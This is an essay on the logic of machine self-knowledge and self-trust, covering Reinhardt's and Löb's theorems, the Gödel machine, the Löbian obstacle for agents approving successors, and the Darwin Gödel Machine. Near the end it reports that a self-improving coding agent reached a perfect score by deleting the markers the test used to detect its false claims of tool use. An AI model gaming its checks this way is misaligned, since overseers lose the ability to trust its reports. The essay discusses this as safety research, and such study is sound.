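Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, uses the language of arithmetic with an added symbol K, so that K(1+1=2) means "I know that 1+1=2". We ask a machine to list everything it knows in this language. If it does this without outside interference, the list is recursively enumerable, and we can study the list without deciding whether the machine is conscious or intelligent. A knowing machine is one whose list satisfies five axioms, each of which holds for all sentences φ and ψ:

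| Axiom | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | K(φ), if φ is a truth of logic | The machine knows every truth of logic. |
| Inference | K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)) | It knows whatever follows from what it knows. |
| Arithmetic | K(φ), if φ is an axiom of Peano arithmetic | It knows elementary arithmetic. |
| Closure | K(φ), if φ is an instance of the three axioms above | It knows that it has these abilities. |
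| Truthfulness | K(φ) → φ | Everything it knows is true. |

The papers on knowing machines call a truthful machine "factive". A machine may be truthful without knowing it. For example, a machine that lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic is truthful, but its list does not contain every sentence of the form K(φ) → φ.

These axioms avoid Benacerraf's paradox because K applies to sentences rather than to their code numbers. The diagonal lemma works on formulas about numbers, so it cannot produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence" directly from K.

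Two more abilities matter here. Write Wₑ for the set of code numbers that program e lists. A machine knows its truthfulness if, for every φ,

K(K(φ) → φ),

and it knows that it has code e if, for every φ,

K(K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ).

Like the reflection principle, both are schemas with one instance for each sentence.

### Reinhardt's theorem

William Reinhardt proved in 1986 that no knowing machine can have both abilities. Alexander's version of the proof supposes that a machine has both and derives a contradiction:

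1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ for which Peano arithmetic proves φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ Wₑ. In other words, φ is equivalent to "φ is not on the list of program e".
2. The machine knows that it has code e, and what it knows is true, so K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ. Together with step 1, this gives K(φ) ↔ ¬φ.
3. Suppose φ is false. Then K(φ) holds by step 2, and since the machine is truthful, φ is true. This is a contradiction, so φ is true.
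4. The machine can follow steps 1 to 3 itself. They use only logic, finitely many axioms of arithmetic, one statement about its code and the statement K(φ) → φ, and it knows all of these. So it knows φ.
5. The machine therefore lists φ, which means ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ. By step 1, φ is false, which contradicts step 3.

Once the machine knows its own code, it can translate "I know φ" into a statement about numbers. The diagonal lemma then applies, and the paradox that the axioms had prevented returns.

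The proof uses the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness only at step 4, and only for the sentence K(φ) → φ. A truthful machine that knows its code therefore cannot know that sentence, although it may know many others like it. For example, since it knows that 1+1=2, it also knows that if it knows 1+1=2, then 1+1=2. It cannot know φ either. We can still conclude that φ is true, because we assume the machine is truthful and we can carry out steps 1 to 3 ourselves. So φ serves as a Gödel sentence for the machine.

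Reinhardt placed the closure axiom after the truthfulness axiom, so closure applied to truthfulness too, and the machine knew it was truthful without a separate assumption. Alexander reversed the order to make that assumption explicit.

Reinhardt also showed that a machine that knows it is truthful cannot know which program produces even a small part of its knowledge, namely the statements it knows of the form "program x does not list x". Suppose the machine knows that a particular program e lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows "program x does not list x". If program e lists e, then the machine knows that program e does not list e, and since what the machine knows is true, program e does not list e. So program e cannot list e. The machine can follow this reasoning, so it knows that program e does not list e. But then e is one of the numbers that program e lists, which is a contradiction.

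### How to build a machine that knows its code

If we no longer require the machine to know that it is truthful, the recursion theorem lets us build a machine that knows its exact code:

1. For each program n, write down a set of axioms A(n). It contains the axioms of logic, inference, arithmetic and closure, the axioms of Peano arithmetic themselves, and the sentence K(ψ) ↔ ⌜ψ⌝ ∈ Wₙ for each ψ. It also contains the statement that the machine knows each of these code sentences.
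2. Let f(n) be a program that lists everything that follows from A(n). By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that lists the same sentences as f(e). So e lists exactly what follows from A(e).
3. Let the machine know exactly what e lists. It then knows that it has code e, because A(e) contains the sentences that express this.
4. All the axioms in A(e) are true of this machine. The code sentences are true because of the way we chose e, and the others are routine to check.
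5. Everything that follows from true axioms is true, so the machine is truthful.

We conclude only at step 5 that the finished machine is truthful. If we had put the sentences K(ψ) → ψ into A(e), we would have had to check them at step 4. To check them, we would need to know that everything that follows from the axioms is true before we knew that the axioms themselves are true.

This machine can treat each statement about its own knowledge as a statement about the numbers that a known program lists. Alexander later gave a stronger version in *A machine that knows its own code*, where the symbol K can apply to formulas with variables. The machine can therefore know facts such as "for every x, I know that program x runs forever if and only if program m lists x", where m is a specific program. Whenever this machine knows something, it also knows that it knows it.

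### How a machine can know that it is truthful

A different definition avoids the circularity if the machine is not required to know its own code. Under this definition, the machine knows ψ if ψ is true and follows from the five axioms of a knowing machine together with the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Whether ψ is true may depend on what the machine knows, but only on its knowledge of sentences shorter than ψ, so the definition builds up from sentences of plain arithmetic.

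Truthfulness now holds by definition, and the other axioms are also true. Every consequence of the axioms is therefore true, so the requirement that ψ be true was redundant. The machine knows exactly what follows from the axioms, and a program can list those consequences. Since K(ψ) → ψ is one of the axioms, the machine knows that it is truthful. Alexander obtained this proof by simplifying earlier ones by Shapiro and Timothy Carlson.

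Such a machine does have a program. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know this too, along with its truthfulness, as long as it did not know which program it was. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- There is a program e such that I know that e lists what I know.
- I know that there is a program e that lists what I know.

Reinhardt's theorem shows that a machine that knows it is truthful cannot know which program it is. Carlson (2000), in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, proved that such a machine can still know that it is some program. More exactly, for each property that the language can express, the machine can know that some program lists the numbers it knows to have that property.

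Carlson needed a more elaborate method for this proof. Alexander (2018), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains it as dividing knowledge into stages indexed by ordinals. K^α stands for what the machine knows at stage α, and knowledge at one stage can only be about knowledge at earlier stages. A sentence that expresses truthfulness then refers to stages already dealt with, so we can prove that everything known is true by going through the stages in order.

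We still have to show that the stages can be removed. Carlson used results about the structure of the ordinals to prove that knowledge "collapses" at the stages ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on. The machine knows a sentence that mentions only stages before ε₀·n at stage ε₀·n if and only if it knows it at stage ε₀·(n+1). Because the machine's knowledge of such sentences doesn't change from one of these stages to the next, we can erase the labels and recover a machine with a single kind of knowledge. The proof uses induction up to ε₀·ω. Alexander found an elementary proof that uses induction only up to ω·ω, but his machine has less knowledge of its own reasoning. For instance, it need not know that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

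Carlson's machine could have its own source code in memory, prove theorems about that program, and run it to confirm that any given sentence the machine knows appears in the output. But the machine could never know that the program lists exactly what it knows. It could also work through Reinhardt's proof and so know, of each program, that it will never know that program to be its own. The idealised mind in Koellner's theory is in the same position.

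In *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, Aldini, Fano and Graziani look for a machine that knows both its own code and its own truthfulness. They start from a machine that knows its code, and consider the statement that its program returns 1 when given its own number. The machine knows that if it knows this statement, then the statement is true. They conclude that a machine that knows which universal machine it is knows its own truthfulness. But their derivation gives only one instance of truthfulness, and every knowing machine has many of these, such as "if I know that 1+1=2, then 1+1=2". The derivation does not provide the instance that Reinhardt's proof shows the machine lacks.

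### Machines that know each other's programs

A machine that cannot know that it is truthful may still know this about another machine. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies infinite families of truthful machines, arranged in an order in which no sequence of machines descends forever. He proves that two arrangements are possible:

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
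| Each machine knows the exact code of | every machine, including itself | the machines below it |
| Each machine knows the truthfulness of | the machines below it | the machines below it and itself |
| Each machine also knows that | | every machine has some code |

In the first arrangement, a machine can know the exact program of a machine above it, but does not know that the higher machine is truthful. The proof uses the recursion theorem to find one program that lists what all the machines know. It then works upward from the lowest machines, which make no claims about anyone's truthfulness, so it covers each machine only after covering all the machines which that machine declares truthful.

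The second arrangement combines Carlson's result with knowledge of other machines' code. Each machine knows about the machines below it everything that Reinhardt's theorem prevents it from knowing about itself. Because each machine also asserts its own truthfulness, the proof cannot simply work upward from machine to machine, and it uses a version of Carlson's stages instead.

Two machines cannot get around Reinhardt's theorem by certifying each other. Suppose each knew the other's code and truthfulness, as well as basic facts about ordinals. By Alexander's theorem about ordinal levels, each would have a higher level than the other, which is impossible. For the same reason, both arrangements fail if the order contains an endless descending sequence and the machines know basic facts about ordinals. If the machines have no vocabulary for ordinals, some orders with endless descending sequences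 do allow both arrangements. Alexander's proof shows that such orders exist but does not construct one.

### What counts as knowing

Reinhardt's theorem depends heavily on the inference axiom. Suppose a machine lists only the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence ψ, the sentences K(ψ) → ψ and K(ψ) ↔ ⌜ψ⌝ ∈ Wₑ, and infers nothing from them. The recursion theorem supplies a program e that lists exactly these sentences, so the code sentences are true. If anything on the list were false, the shortest false sentence on it would have to be some K(ψ) → ψ. But then ψ would be a shorter false sentence on the list, which is a contradiction. So every sentence on the list is true, including those that describe the machine's code and those that express its truthfulness.

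The machine avoids contradiction because it never takes step 4 of Reinhardt's proof. When Schwarz sets out the argument against mechanism in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, he similarly separates the sentences a person accepts from the larger set that those sentences entail. Benacerraf didn't assume that he could prove everything that follows from what he can prove, since some deductions would be too long for him. But the deduction in Reinhardt's proof is short. A superintelligent machine could easily follow it, so failing to draw the conclusion would be a poor way to keep both kinds of self-knowledge.

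When Gödel said in 1951 that a mind equivalent to a machine could never know that it was equivalent, he meant know with mathematical certainty. He allowed that it could know with "empirical certainty" that all the sentences a certain rule produces are true, by checking enough instances or by other inductive reasoning. Aldini and colleagues report that he went further in 1972 and allowed that people might empirically discover a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove the equivalence. Shapiro likewise holds that someone who is in fact machine e cannot prove it but may have very good inductive evidence for it.

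Most machines would learn their code from such evidence anyway. Engineers might show a machine the file it runs from, or the machine might inspect its own memory and compare its outputs with those of a copy. Whether the evidence removes the conflict depends on how the machine uses it.

Suppose a machine keeps two lists, one of sentences it has proved and one of sentences it only has good evidence for. It has proved that everything on its first list is true, and it has strong evidence that program e produces this list. It can then follow Reinhardt's argument and reach the sentence φ, "φ is not on the list of program e". Because one of its premises rests on evidence, φ goes only on the second list. This creates no contradiction, since program e never lists φ and φ is therefore true. The machine has strong evidence for a sentence it cannot prove.

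But let e be a program that produces everything the machine asserts, on either list. If the machine asserts that e is this program, asserts that all its assertions are true, and accepts what follows from its assertions, then it contradicts itself just as before. Reinhardt's proof does not depend on why a sentence is on the list, so assertions based on good evidence lead to the same contradiction as proved ones. Gödel's allowance therefore removes the conflict for the machine's proofs but not for its assertions as a whole. The machine would have to treat some of its assertions as open to error, and not accept everything that would follow if all of them were true.

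### Describing a machine and describing what it does

John von Neumann suggested a different obstacle to self-knowledge, the length of the description. In lectures given in 1949 and published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he said that it is usually simpler to describe what a machine does than to draw its complete diagram, but he thought that the reverse is true of very complicated machines. His example was recognising a triangle. People recognise one even when its sides are curved, only its corners are marked, or its interior is shaded, and covering more cases makes the description longer. He estimated that about two billion of the brain's switching elements serve only to organise what we see. The shortest description of what counts as a visual resemblance might then be a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain.

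Von Neumann said that this reversal followed from a theorem of Gödel's, according to which the description of an object belongs to a higher logical type than the object and is in the limit infinitely longer. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, knew of no such theorem and wrote to ask Gödel about it, pointing out that Gödel's work seemed to show the opposite. The self-referring undecidable sentence can exist only because a formula's code number can sometimes be described in fewer symbols than the formula contains.

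Gödel replied that he could only guess what von Neumann had meant, because they had never discussed it. He thought von Neumann was probably referring to the theorem that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The theorem shows that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract concepts than describing the mechanism itself. But Gödel agreed with Burks that it implies nothing about the number of symbols, and that the description of what the mechanism does may well be the shorter of the two.

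Gödel suggested that the universal Turing machine, which can run any program, fits von Neumann's idea better. Its design is finite and quite short. But no procedure can predict its behaviour in every case, so a complete description of that behaviour would have to list the cases, and the list would never end. He added that this holds only if a complete description must let us work out the answer in every case. A machine could therefore know every line of its own program and still lack a complete description, in this sense, of what the program does.

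## Whether a machine can trust its own proofs

Reinhardt's theorem implies that a truthful machine that knows its own code cannot know every instance of "if I know φ, then φ", though it may know many. A machine that reasons in a formal system is more limited, since it can prove "if my system proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ, as Martin Löb showed in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* has a proof.

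Let F be a formal system that meets Löb's three conditions from the second incompleteness theorem: F proves that each of its theorems is provable, that whatever is provable is provably provable, and that the consequent of an implication is provable if the implication and its antecedent are. Löb's theorem states that if F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, then F proves A. The proof runs as follows:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C for which F proves C ↔ (Prov(⌜C⌝) → A).
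2. So F proves C → (Prov(⌜C⌝) → A). By the first condition, F proves that this implication is provable. Using the third condition twice, F proves Prov(⌜C⌝) → (Prov(⌜Prov(⌜C⌝)⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝)).
3. By the second condition, F proves Prov(⌜C⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜C⌝)⌝). Together with step 2, this gives Prov(⌜C⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝).
4. We assumed that F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. So F proves Prov(⌜C⌝) → A.
5. By step 1, that implication is equivalent to C. So F proves C.
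6. By the first condition, F proves Prov(⌜C⌝). With step 4, F proves A.

This settles Henkin's question. If F proves H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝), then it proves Prov(⌜H⌝) → H, so it proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0=1. Since F refutes 0=1, the sentence Prov(⌜0=1⌝) → 0=1 is equivalent to Con(F). If F proved Con(F), it would therefore prove 0=1, so a consistent F does not prove Con(F).

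Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes more generally that a proof system can show that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a problem for a machine that acts on proofs. Suppose a machine M may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own system, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. M can now prove that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already prove that the check will succeed. If the proof is extremely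 long, M may be able to prove that it exists but never be able to write it out.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which improves itself only on the basis of proofs. Its initial program has two parts. One part deals with the environment and may use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including itself.

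The proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the rewards and costs of each action, and the starting program. The axioms about the environment need not describe it fully, and may, for instance, give only a set of possible probability distributions. Another axiom defines a utility function, such as the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The program contains a description of itself without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

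The searcher tries out short programs whose outputs are proofs. Such a program can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so every line is a correct step. It can also write down a candidate for a new program, called the switchprog. The search succeeds when it reaches a target theorem:

the utility of switching to the switchprog at time t > the utility of continuing the search.

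The machine then hands control to the switchprog, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. The machine can change its utility function only if the change is provably better according to the old one.

The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the present program might find if it kept searching. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that, if the axioms are consistent, switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This optimum is relative to the machine's own searcher, so a machine with a poor searcher has a low standard to beat.

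Consistency is also too weak an assumption when the machine's lifetime has no known bound. Suppose the machine's axioms include those of PA*, and it earns a huge reward if it ever finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The machine can prove that a program that searches for one will succeed, so it may switch to that program and search forever. The optimality theorem therefore needs axioms that prove only true target theorems. Consistency is enough if the lifetime is finite and known and the environment is fully predictable, because a program can then check each target theorem.

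Schmidhuber concedes several limits. The machine can make only the improvements it can prove useful, and a realistic machine must find each proof within its limited time and memory. For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable at all. Reading some parts of memory changes them, so the machine cannot always observe its own state. Physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have theorems that are true only with some probability.

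The search may also be very slow. It divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their initial probabilities, which fall with length. A program specified by 100 two-way choices has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the search may take about 10³⁰ times as long as that program needs. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine will find a faster search method early on. He thinks the limits of provability should not worry us, since people cannot do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt improvements without proof because the improvements work in trials. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's also adopted changes without proof, then undid those that had not been followed by faster gains in reward.

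### An agent that has to approve its successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what such a machine could prove about a successor that also acts on proofs. Their manuscript, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, considers an agent A with a goal G and a formal system T. A takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. One possible action is to build a successor B, which follows the same rule with the same T and G. A would like to argue as follows:

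1. B's program lets it do an action b only after it finds a proof in T. So for every b, if B does b, then T proves "if B does b, then G".
2. If A builds B, then B does some action b.
3. By step 1, T proves "if B does b, then G".
4. Therefore, if B does b, then G.
5. B does b, so G. Building B achieves the goal.

T can carry out every step except step 4, which needs an instance of T's own reflection principle for each action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if it already proves "if B does b, then G". A would therefore have to examine every action open to B before building B, and the purpose of building a successor was to avoid this.

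A could instead try to prove that B never takes a disastrous action. But B avoids such an action only because T has no proof that the action is good, and if T is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. If B searches for a fixed length of time, A can settle the question by running B's whole search, but this repeats all the work B would do.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same gap in a more flexible agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It accepts an alternative only with a proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. We can argue that, as long as T proves only truths, this design never does worse than the default. But the agent cannot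 use our argument to justify a successor of the same design, because it cannot prove that T proves only truths.

Giving the agent the missing axiom does not help. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a system that has its own reflection principle among its axioms, but by Löb's theorem that system proves every sentence. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed, does not care when, and can press it or wait at each moment. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Its later selves reason the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot justify waiting and presses the button, so here the obstacle prevents the failure.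 A repair must let an agent trust good successors without bringing the paradox back.

### Trust that runs out

A system can prove the reflection principle for a weaker one. Let T₀ be Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ, in the uniform version that covers all numbers at once. The sequence resembles Good's, but a line of successors moves down it. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves the instance of reflection needed at step 4. The T₆ agent can then approve a T₅ agent. After seven rewrites the line reaches T₀, and that agent cannot justify any successor by this argument.

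Starting with a larger number only delays the end. An agent could use a system that combines every Tₙ and choose a successor at stage one billion, but any descent through the ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

A line of successors can also use weaker and weaker parts of ZFC. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and for any finite set of them, it proves that the set is consistent and that any statement about numbers that follows from the set is true. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore approve a successor limited to a suitable finite set of axioms. But that set, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so the successor's own successor must be weaker still.

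### Repairs that keep proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a repair that lets every generation use the same system. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. Call the new system T(κ). Its extra axioms are, for each formula φ,

if κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

A proof by a successor therefore supports a slightly weaker conclusion for the parent. Suppose the parent wants to prove that nothing will go wrong during the next κ steps. The successor B starts one step from now and acts only on proofs that nothing will go wrong during the κ steps after its start. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the parent concludes that nothing will go wrong during the κ−1 steps after B starts. The parent checks the one step before B starts, so all κ steps are covered. B can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on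 indefinitely.

The axioms hold for every value of κ. They hold trivially when κ is 0, so every theorem of T(κ) is true for κ = 0. That makes the axioms, and therefore the theorems, true for κ = 1, and the same argument covers each further value. If T(κ) proves that nothing goes wrong for κ steps, we can conclude that nothing ever goes wrong, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, because it would then have proved its own system consistent, so this method gives it no proof that the next ten steps are safe. The method also works only for goals that we can divide into steps.

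Benja Fallenstein found a different repair, an infinite "waterfall" of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves a universal sentence, then the sentence is true. No system in the sequence proves anything false. Because the indices increase, the line of successors never ends.

We can build such a sequence by making the trust conditional. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic with the axiom "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then every universal sentence that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". If set theory is consistent, Tₙ can prove the condition by checking each number up to n.

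To see that this is safe, suppose that some number c codes a contradiction in set theory. This supposition is false but, by the second incompleteness theorem, consistent with set theory. Under it, the condition fails from c onwards, so the axioms added from there on are harmless and T_c proves only truths. The previous system's added axiom, that T_c can be trusted, is therefore true, and the same reasoning applies down to T₀. If some Tₙ actually proved a false universal sentence, a finite check would expose the error, and set theory could then refute the supposition. This is impossible because the supposition is consistent with set theory.

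The trust extends only to universal sentences. "Up to time t, the machine does not destroy the world", for every t, is universal if the environment is computable. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not, so the procrastination paradox does not return. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of rewards over time, as long as later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable. After enough steps, the remaining rewards can make only a small difference, so a comparison of two infinite sums becomes a claim about every pair of finite sums.

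Weaver changes the conditions under which a machine may act. He adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. His axioms allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible and that its consistency statement is too. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" also permits it, so the machine with the assistant can act on the report without checking the proof.

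The machine still cannot infer that A is true. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so the permission is safe. Consistent axioms are not enough, because the system enlarged from PA* proves that 0=1 is assertible, and a machine using it could justify any action by the same rule. Weaver's logic also drops the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

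Approving an independent successor remains harder, because the parent must vouch for actions that nobody has chosen yet. Weaver's solution gives the agents numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each larger than the next by one. The first agent needs a proof that "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... the goal is achieved", with "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times, and its successor needs κ₂ repetitions. A descending series of actual natural numbers would end, but the axioms never fix the values, and any finite part of the series is consistent. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem as stated has a standard one.

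*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops one of the assumptions of Löb's proof. Its agents do not believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem cannot be derived. The logic may describe people well, but it does not help a machine that knows its own proof system, because if the system contains enough arithmetic, the machine can prove that whatever is provable is provably provable.

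*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a more recent analysis that builds on a 2025 result, drops the requirement of certainty. It considers an agent that chooses by expected utility and may be wrong about what its future self would choose. If this mistake lowers utility by at most ε, then the agent's comparison between rewriting itself and staying as it is will also be off by at most ε. The agent still needs a way to shrink this error towards zero as it learns, for all the self-modifications it considers, and the calculation does not show that it has one. Repairs that replace proof with probability also have problems of their own.

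### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites need no separate safeguard, because a proof of a target theorem already covers them all. This is true of any target theorem the machine has proved, but the difficulty is in proving one about a successor that will keep rewriting itself.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Gödel machine encounters the obstacle in two places. If it considers switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that the new machine will accept only true target theorems. It could switch to one with weaker axioms, but its ability to trust its successors would then run out as before.

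They find the other difficulty in comparing a rewrite with continuing the search. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the proof search might find a faulty proof that leads the machine, by luck, to adopt the best possible program. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search.

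This is an obstacle to rewrites whose value depends on the later judgement of a successor that will find things the present machine has not, but it does not block every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the maximum possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. It can prove that a simple lever-pressing program earns this maximum and that waiting would lose reward. The new program accepts no proofs, so the machine does not have to trust any. The machine may also be able to replace a subroutine with a faster one, if it can prove that the new version does exactly the same thing sooner and that this is worth more. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem that only requires the rewrite to be no worse, which an exact copy satisfies.

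### Two ways around the second theorem

Since 1993, the logician Dan Willard has studied systems that prove their own consistency and are in fact consistent. Their basic operations, such as subtraction and division, never produce a number larger than their inputs. Such a system can state that x times y is z, but it does not prove that every two numbers have a product. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs the enormous code numbers that repeated multiplication yields, so the system cannot carry out that proof. Willard can then add an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one.

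A machine using one of these systems could prove that a successor with the same system will never derive a contradiction. It could also keep every universal theorem of Peano arithmetic, suitably reworded, as an axiom. But the result is limited to forms of deduction such as semantic tableaux, in which a proof may not establish a lemma and then use it. Ordinary proofs use lemmas constantly and can become vastly longer without them. The machine also needs to know that its successor's conclusions are true, which consistency does not guarantee. The usual argument that a consistent system proves no false universal sentence combines a proof of the sentence with a counterexample to derive a contradiction, and tableaux leave out that kind of step.

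Sergei Artemov leaves Peano arithmetic unchanged but disputes what counts as a proof of its consistency. In a series of papers that began in 2019, he argues that consistency is a series of statements rather than a single sentence. For each derivation D, the series contains the statement "D does not end in 0=1". A proof of the series is a procedure that turns any D into a proof of its statement, together with a proof that the procedure always works. Peano arithmetic can supply both. Tarski's theorem prevents it from defining truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a single derivation contains only finitely many sentences. It can therefore prove that every line of D is true, which means that D does not end in 0=1. The second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof in Peano arithmetic of the single sentence Con(PA), and Artemov does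 not claim to have one.

Such a proof assures a machine about any derivation it has in front of it. If a successor submits its proofs one by one, the parent can accept each conclusion, but it could already do that by checking the proofs. To let the successor act alone, the parent needs a statement about all future derivations at once. It has "for every D, my system proves that D does not end in a contradiction", but it needs the reflection principle to remove "my system proves that".

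Weaver uses a short argument that goes back to Feferman to show that this general statement is worth little by itself. For each D, the system proves that D is harmless. If D does not end in a contradiction, the system can check this. If it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that D is harmless. Even PA*, which proves its own inconsistency, can prove this general statement about itself. Artemov's procedure gives a better reason in each case because it relies on the truth of every line, but the machine still cannot turn the cases into one general conclusion.

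### Whether anyone needs such proofs

People improve their tools and methods on ordinary evidence. Engineers don't prove that set theory is sound before building a machine, and they wouldn't reject a faster processor because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Critics of this research add that programmers regularly prove useful facts about particular programs, even though Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. Undecidable cases may be no more common in self-improvement than in checking software.

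Designers could also give the machine a fixed rule, such as "you may build successors that use T and pursue G". The machine then needs no proof that T is sound, because its designers have accepted T on its behalf. But the rule covers only the designs they thought of, so the machine could not use it to judge a successor with a better logic or a very different architecture.

Fallenstein and Soares admit that an agent that reasons about the world by formal logic is unrealistic. They defend it as a starting point because they expect machines to use logic when they need very high confidence about a later version's source code. *Vingean Reflection* considers a successor far more intelligent than the machine that has to judge it. The machine cannot work out each of the successor's decisions in advance, so it has to rely on general reasons to think they will be good.

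The case for proof depends largely on how many times a machine will rewrite itself. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing irreparable damage. A thousand rewrites are then almost certainly safe, but the chance that a billion all go well is practically zero (about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰). Even if the risk per rewrite were one in a billion, that chance would be only about 37 per cent. Ordinary testing cannot establish error rates this low.

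A formal proof does not by itself establish that a machine is reliable, because its axioms about the hardware or the goal may be wrong. Calculating the risk of error by compounding it across successive versions assumes that no later version can detect and repair a mistake, whereas engineers rely on backups and can return to an earlier version. Proofs therefore matter most when nobody can undo the machine's errors.

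### Testing in place of proof

The machine-learning systems now named after Gödel do not prove that their rewrites are useful. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to implement Schmidhuber's idea with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, edit and run software. Since the agent is itself software, improving it is a coding task. The agent can change its own tools and working methods, while the language model stays the same.

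The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it selects parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Each parent examines records of its failures, proposes a change and edits a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it still works and can still edit code. An agent with a mediocre score can stay in the archive because one of its descendants may be good. The agents cannot modify the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive.

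On SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent over the run. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came from changes such as better editing tools and a step that produces several solutions and compares them.

Löb's theorem does not limit this system, because the system never has to prove that an agent's judgement is reliable. But a score measures only how an agent did on the test problems, and an agent can raise its score without getting better at the task. When the researchers asked the system to reduce agents' false claims of having used tools, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect those claims. A proof that agents no longer made such claims would have ruled this out, but only if someone had first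 defined the claims correctly in the axioms.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that a good score is also an unreliable guide to how good an agent's descendants will be. Their system judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, and uses the descendants' results to decide which branch to develop. This is closer to the original target theorem, which compares the long-term consequences of a rewrite, not just its immediate benefit, but the system estimates those consequences from a sample of descendants. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computation. An agent developed with a small model and then run with a larger one matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

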